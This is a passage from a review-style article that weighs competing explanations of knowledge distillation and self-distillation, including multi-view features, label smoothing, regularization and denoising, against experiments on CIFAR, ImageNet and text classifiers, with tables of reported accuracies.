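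Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) challenge the theory most directly in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and defined a network's features as the 50 main directions of variation in its last hidden layer. They grouped directions that were strongly correlated across networks, which gave 680 distinct features, and recorded which of these were active in each test image.

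In the multi-view theory, every network correctly classifies images that contain all the features of their class, while images with only one feature are harder. Jiang and colleagues found instead that networks were most confident about images with few active features, and that images with many were often unusual examples or seen from rare angles. Some features were also far more common than others, and more networks learned the common ones. They therefore proposed a model in which typical images contain a few common features and unusual images contain many rare ones.

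Random initialization still matters in their model, because different networks learn different rare features. But networks are no longer equally likely to learn each feature. If a teacher and student both favour common features, the student would have less to learn from the teacher than the theorem assumes, as in the earlier calculation where nine networks in ten learned v₁.

The relation between the number of active features and confidence may depend on the dataset. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, applied the same method to CIFAR-100 and found that confident predictions were associated with more active features, not fewer. They suggest that one feature may be enough to recognize a car, while telling a beaver from an otter takes several.

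Kang and Kim also compared 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on labels with 20 distilled from a much larger network, ResNet-152. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the label-trained networks shared 96. This supports the idea that students acquire their teachers' features. But an average image activated about 60 features in the students and 71 in the label-trained networks. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation removes rare features specific to particular images. That seems to conflict with the multi-view theory, in which a student ends up with more features.

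The conflict may come from the counting method. A feature counts as active in an image if any of the 20 networks of that kind uses it. Twenty students that all learned the same features would therefore have a lower total than 20 networks that each learned different ones, even if every student learned more features than any of those networks. The lower count thus fits both explanations, as does the small gain from averaging distilled students. Counting each network's features separately could help distinguish the explanations, especially if teacher and student had the same architecture.

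## Experiments that alter the teacher's soft labels

Researchers can test more directly what students gain from soft labels by changing the labels before training and measuring how much of the gain remains. Soft labels are less extreme than hard ones, and they also show how the teacher's confidence varies between examples and which wrong classes it assigns the most probability. Only the information about wrong classes is dark knowledge in Hinton and colleagues' sense.

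### Soft labels as less noisy targets

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) gave dark knowledge a statistical meaning. Some photographs are ambiguous enough that people would label them differently. A photograph's *true class probabilities* are the proportions of people who would choose each label if many people labelled photographs like it. A hard label is one random draw from these probabilities, and the ideal soft label is the probabilities themselves.

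Suppose the true probabilities for a blurry photograph are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and the student gives cat a probability of 0.8. With cross-entropy, the student's loss is 0.22 if the label happens to be "cat" and 1.61 if it happens to be "dog". The average is 0.64 and the variance is 0.40. A soft label of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a loss of 0.64 every time. For N training examples, the variance of the average loss falls by

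(1/N) · (average over examples of the variance of the loss due to the random label)

The reduction is zero if every label is certain. Otherwise, the student's training loss is usually closer to its true expected loss.

A real teacher can only estimate the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues proved that the expected squared gap between the student's training loss and its true expected loss is at most

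(1/N) · Var(loss under the teacher's labels) + c · (average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones)²

where c is a constant. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. If the teacher gives every blurry photograph 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is always 0.14 too high, a squared error of 0.019. Hard labels have an expected squared error of 0.40/N, so the teacher's labels are better with fewer than 21 such photographs and worse with more.

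A more accurate teacher does not necessarily have better probabilities, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. A teacher that gives every blurry photograph a 0.99 probability of being a cat is as accurate as one that gives 0.7. In a simulation, Menon and colleagues distorted the true probabilities without changing the most likely class, so all the teachers had the same accuracy, but the undistorted one produced the best student. They also distilled image networks of 8 to 56 layers into an 8-layer network on CIFAR-100. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their log-loss on test images got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

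A teacher's predictions can be closer than the labels to the true probabilities, for example because the teacher averages out label noise. The theorem does not cover ordinary self-distillation, because it assumes that teacher and student are trained on separate data. Menon and colleagues point to *cross-fitting* as a remedy, in which each teacher labels only examples left out of its own training. Their result is also an upper bound, which they say may be loose. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that lower variance does not by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate.

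### Shuffled classes and example weights

Furlanello and colleagues tested dark knowledge in true self-distillation, using pure distillation on CIFAR-100 with DenseNets, a family of image networks. In one test, they left the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes. If the teacher gave a photograph 0.90 for beaver and 0.08 for otter, the 0.08 might go to truck. Shuffling preserves the teacher's confidence but removes the information about which classes are similar.

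In the other test, students learned from hard labels, and the teacher's highest probability was used only to weight each example's loss. This weighting imitates how soft labels change the gradient. If the student gives the correct class a probability q, the gradient on that class's logit has size 1 − q under a hard label and p − q under a soft label that gives the class probability p. With q = 0.2, the gradient under the soft label is 88% as large as under the hard label if p = 0.9, but only 38% as large if p = 0.5. Distillation might therefore help simply by giving less weight to examples the teacher is uncertain about.

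These are the test errors, including a second ordinary student that differs from the first only in its random seed:

| Network | Teacher | Student | Second student | Shuffled classes | Weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.61% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.62% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.26% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
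| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.13% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

Students trained on shuffled labels beat their teachers every time, but by less than ordinary students did. Weighting helped two networks, made no difference to one and harmed the largest. The two ordinary students of DenseNet-112-33 differ by 0.66 points, more than any shuffled student gained, so the shuffled students' consistent gain across networks is better evidence than the result for any single network.

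Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, repeated both tests on CIFAR-10 with five runs each and added controls for the weights. Their teacher had ten convolutional layers and an accuracy of 90.04%, and their students were smaller:

| Training method | Eight-layer student | Six-layer student |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 86.86% | 85.18% |
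| Teacher's soft labels | 88.48% | 86.55% |
| Soft labels with shuffled classes | 87.73% | 86.30% |
| Hard labels, weighted by the teacher's confidence | 87.03% | 85.65% |
| The same weights, shuffled among examples | 87.41% | 85.74% |
| Random weights | 87.22% | 85.25% |

Weights assigned to the wrong examples worked at least as well as the teacher's own weights. So any small benefit from weighting doesn't come from the teacher's information about which examples are uncertain. Gu and colleagues suggest that uneven weights might help the optimizer escape saddle points, but they did not test this.

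### Label smoothing and teachers that know very little

*Label smoothing* makes labels less extreme without any teacher. It replaces a hard label with

(1 − ε) · hard label + ε · (equal probabilities for all K classes)

Label smoothing with ten classes and ε = 0.1 gives the correct class a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, pointed out that this is the mixed distillation target at temperature 1, with ξ = ε and a teacher that assigns every class equal probability. They argued that distillation works largely as a learned form of label smoothing, so the teacher's outputs might not need to contain much information about the classes.

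They tested this with teachers whose training they had stopped very early. The students were MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, two compact image networks, with accuracies of 68.4% and 70.3% on CIFAR-100 when trained on labels alone:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | MobileNetV2's gain (points) | ShuffleNetV2's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 after 1 epoch | 15.5% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 75.9% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
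| ResNet-50 after 50 epochs | 45.8% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 78.2% | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Small teachers also helped larger students. MobileNetV2 raised ResNet-18 from 75.9% to 77.3%, slightly more than ResNet-18 gained from self-distillation.

The students could learn from such poor teachers because the loss still included the original labels, which corrected the teachers' mistakes. However, the results do not show that class similarity is unnecessary. With 100 classes, an accuracy of 15.5% is more than fifteen times chance, and a network can learn that beavers look more like otters than like trucks well before it can tell beavers from otters.

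Yuan and colleagues' other test removes class similarity completely. They invented a teacher that always gives the correct class 0.99 and divides the rest equally, then softened its predictions with a temperature of 20 or more. At a temperature of 20 with 100 classes, the correct class gets only 1.6% and each of the others about 1%. These are the gains on CIFAR-100, in percentage points:

| Student | Self-distillation | Larger teacher | Invented teacher | Label smoothing |
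|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.58 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.49 | 1.39 |

On ImageNet, the invented teacher raised the accuracy of four networks by an average of 0.47 points, and self-distillation raised it by 0.49.

So a target with no information beyond the correct label can match the whole gain from self-distillation. Self-distillation may still work in a different way, since two different regularizers can improve a network by the same amount. The invented teacher also did much better than label smoothing for the two compact networks, although neither target contains class similarities. Part of the gain may come from the form of the loss, because Yuan and colleagues' distillation loss, unlike label smoothing, also softens the student's predictions.

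*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) disputes the claim that distillation is a form of label smoothing. Label smoothing makes a network less confident, but in experiments on four classification tasks, distillation sometimes made predictions more confident. Although each experiment used only one random seed, a single clear counterexample is enough to refute a general equivalence.

### How confidence varies between examples

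Label smoothing softens every label equally, but a teacher softens some more than others. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) argued that this variation, which they called *confidence diversity*, is important. They measured it as the entropy, across the training set, of the probability the teacher gives to the labelled class. A teacher that gives this class a probability of 0.85 for every image has no confidence diversity, while one whose probabilities range from 0.7 to 1 can have the same average but much more diversity.

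Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) ran ten rounds of pure self-distillation with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 1. Test accuracy, the teachers' average uncertainty and their confidence diversity all tended to rise. To find out whether uncertainty or diversity mattered, they then distilled a single teacher at different temperatures. Average uncertainty kept rising with temperature, but diversity and student accuracy levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5. One round at a well-chosen temperature beat the best of the ten earlier rounds by a wide margin, which suggests that those rounds were a slow way of softening the labels.

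This is only a correlation, so Zhang and Sabuncu also compared self-distillation with label smoothing at the same average softness. They adjusted the temperature until the labelled class had an average target of 0.85, the same as with label smoothing. Self-distillation was more accurate in every comparison, with ResNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB-200. But the teacher's labels also reflected similarities between classes, which smoothed labels do not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

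Zhang and Sabuncu used a method they called *Beta smoothing* to separate the effect of varying confidence across images from the effect of class similarities. It ranks the images in each training batch by the network's confidence, draws random target probabilities for the correct classes, and gives the highest targets to the highest-ranked images. The wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, so the targets contain no class similarities. Beta smoothing beat label smoothing in every case except ResNet on CIFAR-100, and on CUB-200 it did about as well as self-distillation. When the researchers assigned the random targets without using the ranking, the results were generally much worse.

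This seems to contradict Gu and colleagues, who found that it made no difference which examples got which weights, but the two experiments changed different things. Weighting an example's hard-label loss changes how fast the student learns it, but the loss is still lowest when the student gives the label a probability of 1. With a softer target, the loss is lowest at a smaller probability. The teacher's confidence may therefore matter when it sets the target, even if it is useless for weighting examples.

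Zhang and Sabuncu also found that students gained less from distillation when they were trained with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or with more data. Both results fit the view that distillation is a regularizer.

### Testing the three effects separately

Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, built targets that each contain part of a teacher's soft label. One keeps the teacher's probability for the correct class and divides the rest equally, which preserves the teacher's confidence in each image but removes class similarity. Another contains only class similarity. It gives every image of a class the same soft label, calculated from how similar the classes' weights are in the teacher's last layer. They distilled ResNet-56 into ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-152 into ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with four runs of each:

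| Training target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 72.51% | 76.34% |
| Label smoothing | 73.87% | 76.83% |
| Teacher's confidence only | 75.08% | 77.00% |
| Class similarity only | 74.30% | 76.95% |
| Average of the confidence and similarity targets | 75.24% | 77.17% |
| Full soft labels | 75.94% | 77.49% |

Every target in the table except the hard labels also smooths the labels, so the gains overlap and do not add up to the total. On CIFAR-100, the teacher's confidence added 1.21 points to the gain from label smoothing, and class similarity added 0.43. On ImageNet, confidence added 0.17 points and class similarity added 0.12.

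The average of the two targets still falls short of full soft labels, by 0.70 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.32 on ImageNet. Among other things, it lacks information about how similarity between classes varies from image to image, such as when one beaver image looks more like an otter than another beaver image does. In the multi-view account, this information teaches a student a missing feature. The gap is therefore consistent with that account, although a better way of combining the two targets might also have narrowed it.

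Only the larger probabilities seem to matter. On CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues kept the teacher's 25 highest probabilities, made the other 75 equal, and got a slightly better student, with 76.17% accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu set the lowest half of the teacher's probabilities to zero and found little change on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

Tang and colleagues also generated data with 50 classes in ten groups and varied how similar the classes within a group were. When the classes were unrelated, the confidence-only target raised accuracy by 18.6 points and full soft labels raised it by 17.5. At the highest similarity reported, the gains were 9.2 and 10.6 points, respectively. Information about class similarities thus became useful once the classes were actually similar. However, the similarity-only target raised accuracy by 13.5 points even when the classes were unrelated, so much of that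 gain must have come from smoothing.

Another test is to remove similarity information from the teacher itself. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that teachers trained with label smoothing can be more accurate but produce worse students, and attributes this to label smoothing erasing the relative sizes of the wrong classes' logits. Tang and colleagues confirmed the effect on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing raised their teacher's accuracy from 75.39% to 76.69% but lowered its student's from 76.00% to 75.02%. The accuracy of the student trained only on the teacher's confidence also fell, from 74.81% to 74.13%. Lost similarity cannot explain that decline, because that student never received any similarity information. Tang and colleagues found that label smoothing had also distorted how the teacher's confidence varied between images.

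*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argues that the teacher's quality matters more than whether it was trained with label smoothing. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are much rarer than others, label smoothing lowered a ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy from 73.7% to 72.9% and its ResNet-50 student's from 74.1% to 72.8%. Because smoothing made the teacher worse, this result cannot show whether losing information about the similarity between classes also hurt the student.

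### Fewer features per image

Experiments that change the labels show which information helps the student, but not how the student uses it. In a June 2026 study, Kang and Kim found that distilled students had fewer active features per image than label-trained networks. Because the students reached high confidence with fewer features, Kang and Kim conclude that the students' features are more discriminative. They did not remove individual features to measure how much each contributed.

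Although the students used fewer features overall, they tended to use more than the label-trained networks on difficult images. This makes the study easier to reconcile with the multi-view account, in which a network that lacks a useful feature memorizes the images that depend on it. A student that learned the feature would have less to memorize, so it could gain features shared by many images, lose others specific to a few, and end up with fewer in total.

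Kang and Kim also asked whether a teacher is needed to identify similar classes. They averaged the soft labels of ResNet-152 teachers within each class and found a correlation of 0.85 between these averages and the mistakes of ResNet-18 networks trained on labels. A network's own mistakes therefore reveal most of the broad similarities between classes, which helps explain how a teacher no larger than its student could supply them.

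They then alternated between training networks on hard labels and on soft labels made from the networks' own mistakes. Compared with training only on hard labels for the same 200 epochs, this raised accuracy by 1.0 point for ResNet-18, 0.3 for ResNet-34 and 0.2 for ResNet-50, but lowered it by 0.3 for DenseNet-121. The larger gains they report come from comparing 300 epochs of the alternating training with only 200 on hard labels. Similarity between whole classes thus seems to add little on its own, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

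### How much of the gain survives without class similarity

The most direct estimates come from experiments that kept the teacher's confidence in each image and destroyed only the information about which wrong classes were plausible. The gains here are in percentage points over training on hard labels:

| Experiment | Wrong classes | Teacher | Full gain | Gain without similarity | Share surviving |
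|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furlanello and colleagues, average of four networks | Shuffled | Same architecture | 0.99 | 0.38 | 38% |
| Gu and colleagues, eight-layer student | Shuffled | Larger | 1.62 | 0.87 | 54% |
| Gu and colleagues, six-layer student | Shuffled | Larger | 1.37 | 1.12 | 82% |
| Tang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Evened out | Larger | 3.43 | 2.57 | 75% |
| Tang and colleagues, ImageNet | Evened out | Larger | 1.15 | 0.66 | 57% |

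Without the teacher's information about similarities between classes, roughly 40% of the gain survives in self-distillation, and between half and four-fifths survives when the teacher is larger than the student. The self-distillation figure is the least certain because it comes from a single experiment, and using Furlanello and colleagues' second set of students would raise it to 45%. Shuffling may also underestimate what survives because, unlike evening out the probabilities, it gives the student false similarities.

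Smoothing alone does not explain the share of the gain that survives shuffling, because the teacher's confidence also depends on how similar the classes are. A teacher may have low confidence on a photograph of a beaver largely because the animal looks like an otter. Shuffling removes the information about which class the beaver resembles but preserves the low confidence, so the student still learns that the photograph is ambiguous.

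These experiments also cannot show why the lost share mattered. Shuffling the probabilities for the wrong classes should hurt whether accurate ones help by reducing the variance of the training loss or by teaching the student features it would otherwise miss. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to change something for which they predict different results, such as how much the teacher and student differ in their learned features.

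## Experiments in which the explanations predict different outcomes

Four kinds of experiment come closer to separating the explanations. They test whether models with fixed features gain from self-distillation, whether further rounds help, what happens when a student copies its teacher more closely, and whether clean labels leave anything to gain. The table gives the simplest version of each prediction, with the results in the last row:

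| Explanation | Kernel models | Repeated rounds | Closer imitation of the teacher | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven regularization | Gain only if the teacher is under-regularized | Accuracy rises, then falls | Gain shrinks | Gain if the teacher overfits |
| Averaging of label noise | Gain if labels are noisy | Gain until the student has corrected the errors | Gain shrinks | Little or no gain |
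| Multi-view features | No gain | Further gains, each smaller than the last | Gain shrinks as the student loses its own features | Gain |
| Informative soft labels | Some gain | Gain while the soft labels keep improving | Gain grows | Gain if classes are ambiguous or alike |
| Flatter minima | No gain, since there is only one minimum | Gain while the minima get flatter | No clear prediction | Gain |
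| Easier optimization | Faster training, same final accuracy | No lasting gain | No clear prediction | Little benefit |
| Observed | 3 of 13 students gained | One gain, then mostly small changes | Gain shrank | Gains on some datasets only |

A student that copied its teacher perfectly could not outperform it, so three of the explanations make the same prediction about close imitation. Their predictions differ on how a student that outperforms its teacher will differ from it.

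### Kernel models

Allen-Zhu and Li tested self-distillation on ordinary networks and on kernel models built from networks. In these kernel models, a network's random starting weights fix the features, so the multi-view theory predicts no gain for them.

Five of the models used a popular form of the neural tangent kernel. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network behind the kernel | Best of ten models trained on labels | Self-distilled student | Change (points) |
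|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ten-layer network | 64.36% | 65.24% | +0.88 |
| ResNet10-2 | 69.15% | 66.09% | −3.06 |
| ResNet16-2 | 68.32% | 70.61% | +2.29 |
| ResNet16-5 | 74.21% | 75.66% | +1.45 |
| ResNet10-10 | 76.66% | 74.46% | −2.20 |

These five gained and lost about equally often. In eight further comparisons, which used other kernels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every student lost 0.5 to 4.3 points. Ordinary networks improved in all twelve comparisons. ResNet-28-2, for example, rose from 76.38% to 78.12% on CIFAR-100.

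The contrast is smaller than it looks because the kernel models are compared with the best of ten runs, and the networks with the average of ten. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For ResNet-28-2, whose standard deviation was 0.23 points, using the best run as the baseline would reduce the gain from 1.7 points to about 1.4. Allen-Zhu and Li do not give standard deviations for the kernel models. If they were about one point, seven of the thirteen kernel students would have beaten the average of their label-trained counterparts, whereas three beat the best.

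But the ridge theorems do not predict a gain in every kernel model. Dang and colleagues note that pure distillation can make an over-regularized model worse, and *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) makes the same point about students that see only the teacher's predictions on new inputs. The uneven-regularization explanation therefore predicts mixed results across kernel models with different amounts of regularization. The results are also consistent with the denoising explanation, because the labels were nearly clean. Das and Sanghavi's linear probes, which also have fixed features, lost a little accuracy when the labels were nearly clean.

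Defenders of the kernel theory can also point out that its theorems assume the student and teacher share a kernel. Allen-Zhu and Li's student started from new random weights, so its features would have differed from its teacher's.

Uneven regularization may well operate in networks, but it does not explain why kernel models and networks differ when the teacher is an ensemble. Ensembles that averaged ten kernel models beat the best single model by 2 to 8 points, so the teacher was clearly better than any model of the student's size. But only two of thirteen students distilled from such ensembles beat the best single model. Among ordinary networks, every student of an ensemble beat the average single network. A kernel ensemble does better because it has more features than any one of its models, and a student with fixed features cannot learn the ones it lacks.

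### Further rounds

If each new student kept its teacher's features and added some of its own, accuracy should keep rising from round to round. Pham and colleagues tested this with three rounds on CIFAR-10, using two networks and three mixing weights, with and without strong data augmentation. These are some of the averages over three runs:

| Network | Strong augmentation | ξ | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
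|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | No | 0.5 | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.5 | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.8 | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16 | No | 0.5 | 94.39% | 94.50% | 94.26% | 94.16% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 0.5 | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.36% | 96.39% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view theory may not be enough to explain self-distillation, but the changes are tiny. In the first row, accuracy fell by 0.24 points in the second round, or 24 of the 10,000 test images. The standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.11 points for that difference, and with only three runs a drop of twice the standard error is not conclusive. Three runs also could not reliably detect the rise that the theory predicts. If each round halves the errors due to missing features, the second round should gain half as much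 as the first, which here is about 14 images.

Without strong augmentation, accuracy fell in the second round in all six combinations of network and mixing weight, by an average of 0.19 points, more than the 0.14 points gained in the first round. This counts against steady accumulation and fits the rise and fall that uneven regularization predicts. With strong augmentation, accuracy rose in three combinations and fell in three. ResNet18 improved in every round at both ξ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.2, so later rounds can still improve accuracy.

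On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 95.23% to 95.94%, then fell to 95.67% and 95.17%. This is the clearest rise and fall in the paper, but Pham and colleagues report no spread for these figures.

Two of their other experiments suggest how the multi-view theory could be defended. In the first, they distilled ensembles of two to nine networks, and the students got better as the ensembles grew. Students can therefore learn more when their teacher has more to teach. In the second, they averaged each teacher with its successive students and compared the result with an average of independently trained networks. The average of independent networks did better at every mixing weight, and the gap was largest when the students relied most on their teachers. The difference between the teacher's logits and the student's also shrank with each round of distillation.

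Unlike the student in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, a student trained on soft labels from the start might learn mostly the features its teacher already has, so later students may have few features of their own to add. This would explain why later students did not improve, but not why their accuracy fell. It also requires dropping the claim that teacher and student learn features independently.

### Well-tuned teachers

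Pham and colleagues' students surpassed well-tuned teachers on both CIFAR datasets, which counts against the suspicion that self-distillation merely repairs poor tuning:

| Dataset | Network | Strong augmentation | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | No | 94.39% | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | Yes | 96.19% | 96.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Yes | 97.16% | 97.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | No | 76.30% | 77.73% |
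| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | Yes | 78.22% | 80.71% |

The comparison slightly favours the students. On CIFAR-10, the table gives the result for the best of three mixing weights, and in the experiments with repeated rounds Pham and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest test accuracy. These choices could matter for a gain of 0.11 points but would hardly affect one of 2.5 points. The teachers could also have been better. Without strong augmentation, a training method that directly seeks flat minima brought ResNet18 to 96.25% on CIFAR-10 with no teacher, above the student's 95.84%.

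The gain on CIFAR-100 was larger with strong augmentation than without it. This is hard to explain with the multi-view theory, as are the gains that Allen-Zhu and Li's networks made despite cutout. It is equally hard to explain with uneven regularization, because augmentation reduces overfitting and should leave less for distillation to fix. Defenders of either explanation would have to show that these augmentations left most of the problem that distillation is supposed to fix.

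### Students that copy more closely

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured fidelity directly, mainly through agreement, the share of test examples for which student and teacher predict the same class. It used pure distillation, so no original labels pulled the students away from their teachers.

"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" tested whether a student would copy its teacher more closely if it trained on more inputs labelled by the teacher. It distilled a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 into another ResNet-56, adding up to 50,000 artificial images from an image generator. As the number of added images grew, the student agreed with the teacher on more of the test set, though still on less than 80% of it, and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the same extra images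 raised both agreement and accuracy, so the artificial images themselves probably did not cause the self-distilled student's loss of accuracy.

On an easier task, Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits to about 85% accuracy, then distilled it into an identical network using hundreds of thousands of further images. The student copied its teacher successfully, agreeing with it on more than 99% of test images, and was no more accurate.

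These results weaken the simplest form of the dark-knowledge explanation, in which a student improves by picking up more of what its teacher has learned. That explanation still works when the teacher is an ensemble, because an ensemble's predictions are better than a single model's. For self-distillation, proponents can fall back on Menon and colleagues' version, in which soft labels help because they are closer than hard labels to the true class probabilities. The student should then match those probabilities rather than the teacher's errors.

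Stanton and colleagues also investigated why students fail to copy their teachers. A ResNet-20 student matched its ResNet-20 teacher's predictions on only 79% of its training images after 300 epochs, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. When it started a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights, it still converged to a different solution with a higher loss. When it started three-eighths of the way, it converged to the teacher's solution and matched its predictions almost completely.

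The easier-optimization explanation does not easily explain this disagreement, since it says that distillation takes a student quickly to the solution it would have reached anyway. Its defenders can reply that the theorems cover only simple models and that a network may have many solutions of similar accuracy, so a student could quickly reach a good solution that differs from its teacher's. Stanton and colleagues' own diagnosis, failed optimization, explains why the student disagrees with its teacher but not why it is right more often than wrong when it does.

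### The same starting weights

One of Stanton and colleagues' controls also bears on the multi-view theory, in which a network's random starting weights decide which features it learns. On this theory, a student that starts from its teacher's initial weights should learn the same features and gain nothing from distillation. Over ten trials, such students were indistinguishable in accuracy from students with new random starting weights. Their predictions matched their teachers' on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for the others, although their internal activations were slightly more similar to the teachers'.

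There are two replies. First, ordinary training also shuffles and alters the images at random, which may send two networks with the same starting weights towards different features. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof has no such randomness because every step uses the whole training set. Second, the students learned from soft labels alone, without the hard-label training that gives a student its own features in the theorem. A stronger test would repeat the comparison with both kinds of label and keep the order of the images the same.

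### How students depart from their teachers

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that students depart from their teachers in a pattern. If arbitrary copying mistakes were what helped, any disturbance of the student would help as much as distillation. For each example, the researchers compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the class the teacher rated most likely. In all 18 of their image experiments, students tended to be even less confident than their teachers on test images where the teacher had low confidence. In 13 of the 18, the same happened on training images.

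They traced this exaggeration to gradient descent's preference for the strong directions of the data, the same preference that makes early stopping work. With very small steps, the fraction of the signal that a linear teacher learns in time T becomes 1 − e^(−dT). A student that trains on its predictions for time t learns

(1 − e^(−dt)) · (1 − e^(−dT))

With the eigenvalues used earlier and T = t = 0.2, the fractions are:

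| Model | d = 10 | d = 1 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.865 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| Student | 0.748 | 0.033 | 0.0004 |
| Teacher stopped earlier, at T = 0.138 | 0.748 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The models in the last two rows have learned the strongest direction equally well, but the student has learned much less of the weaker ones. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this holds for any two unequal eigenvalues. Distillation therefore strengthens the effect of early stopping in gradient descent, whereas Mobahi and colleagues had argued that it opposes that effect in their setting. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss, the first-layer weights showed the same pattern for almost every randomly sampled pair of directions.

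To connect the two kinds of exaggeration, they made 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong. Wrong labels depend mostly on the weak directions, so a student should fit them even less than its teacher. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images, and the student had even lower confidence, as in the ten-photograph example.

This supports uneven regularization and denoising together, and counters the complaint that the kernel theory is irrelevant to real networks. It does not rule out the multi-view theory, since a network could shrink some directions while learning a new feature. Nagarajan and colleagues object that better feature learning cannot be the general explanation, because distillation also helps linear models. They add that on CIFAR-100 a network improves even if distillation starts late in training. The CIFAR-100 result is a weaker objection than it seems, because distillation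 also starts late in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem.

In most of the experiments with text classifiers, by contrast, students were more confident than their teachers where the teachers were already confident. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* takes similar changes in confidence as evidence against treating distillation as regularization at all. The linear formula cannot produce these changes, because the student never learns more of any direction than its finished teacher did.

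### Gains and losses on clean labels

Nagarajan and colleagues' results also show how far gains depend on noisy labels. These are some of their self-distillation experiments. The last four rows use RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, for text classification:

| Dataset | Network | Teacher's training accuracy | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20% wrong labels | ResNet-56 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 72.7% |
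| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 99.97% | 72.52% | 74.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNet-v2 | 89.34% | 62.75% | 63.28% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 78.0% | 69.35% | 69.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | RoBERTa-Small | 100% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| AGNews (news topics) | RoBERTa-Small | 96.3% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | RoBERTa-Medium | 92.3% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
| MNLI (logical relations) | RoBERTa-Medium | 88.2% | 83.8% | 83.5% |

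Adding many wrong labels to CIFAR-100 raised the gain from self-distillation only from 2.0 to 2.9 points. If denoising explained the whole gain, the original dataset would need to contain a great many errors. "Noise" could be defined to include ambiguous images, for which any single label is partly arbitrary, but that would make the explanation similar to Menon and colleagues' account of soft labels.

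Exaggerating the teacher's preferences does not always help. On ImageNet, the student exaggerated its teacher's confidence and gained nothing. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that distillation hurts when the teacher has not fitted its training labels well enough, since the student then fits useful directions even less. They trained one ResNet-56 teacher to fit all of CIFAR-100 and another to fit only half of it, then distilled both on the whole dataset. Distillation helped the first teacher's student and harmed the second's. Switching from soft to hard labels partway through training helped the second student and hurt the first.

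Training accuracy alone cannot explain which students improve on their teachers. The MobileNet teacher on Tiny-ImageNet fitted only 89% of its labels and its student still outperformed it, while the AGNews teacher fitted 96% and its student did worse than its teacher. The multi-view theory is another possible explanation for the text results. If the teacher and student start from the same pretrained weights, they probably share most of their features, so the student has little to learn from the teacher.

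On ImageNet, Stanton and colleagues' self-distilled students reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for their teachers. But the researchers trained the teachers with weight decay and the students without it, so distillation may not account for the whole gain.

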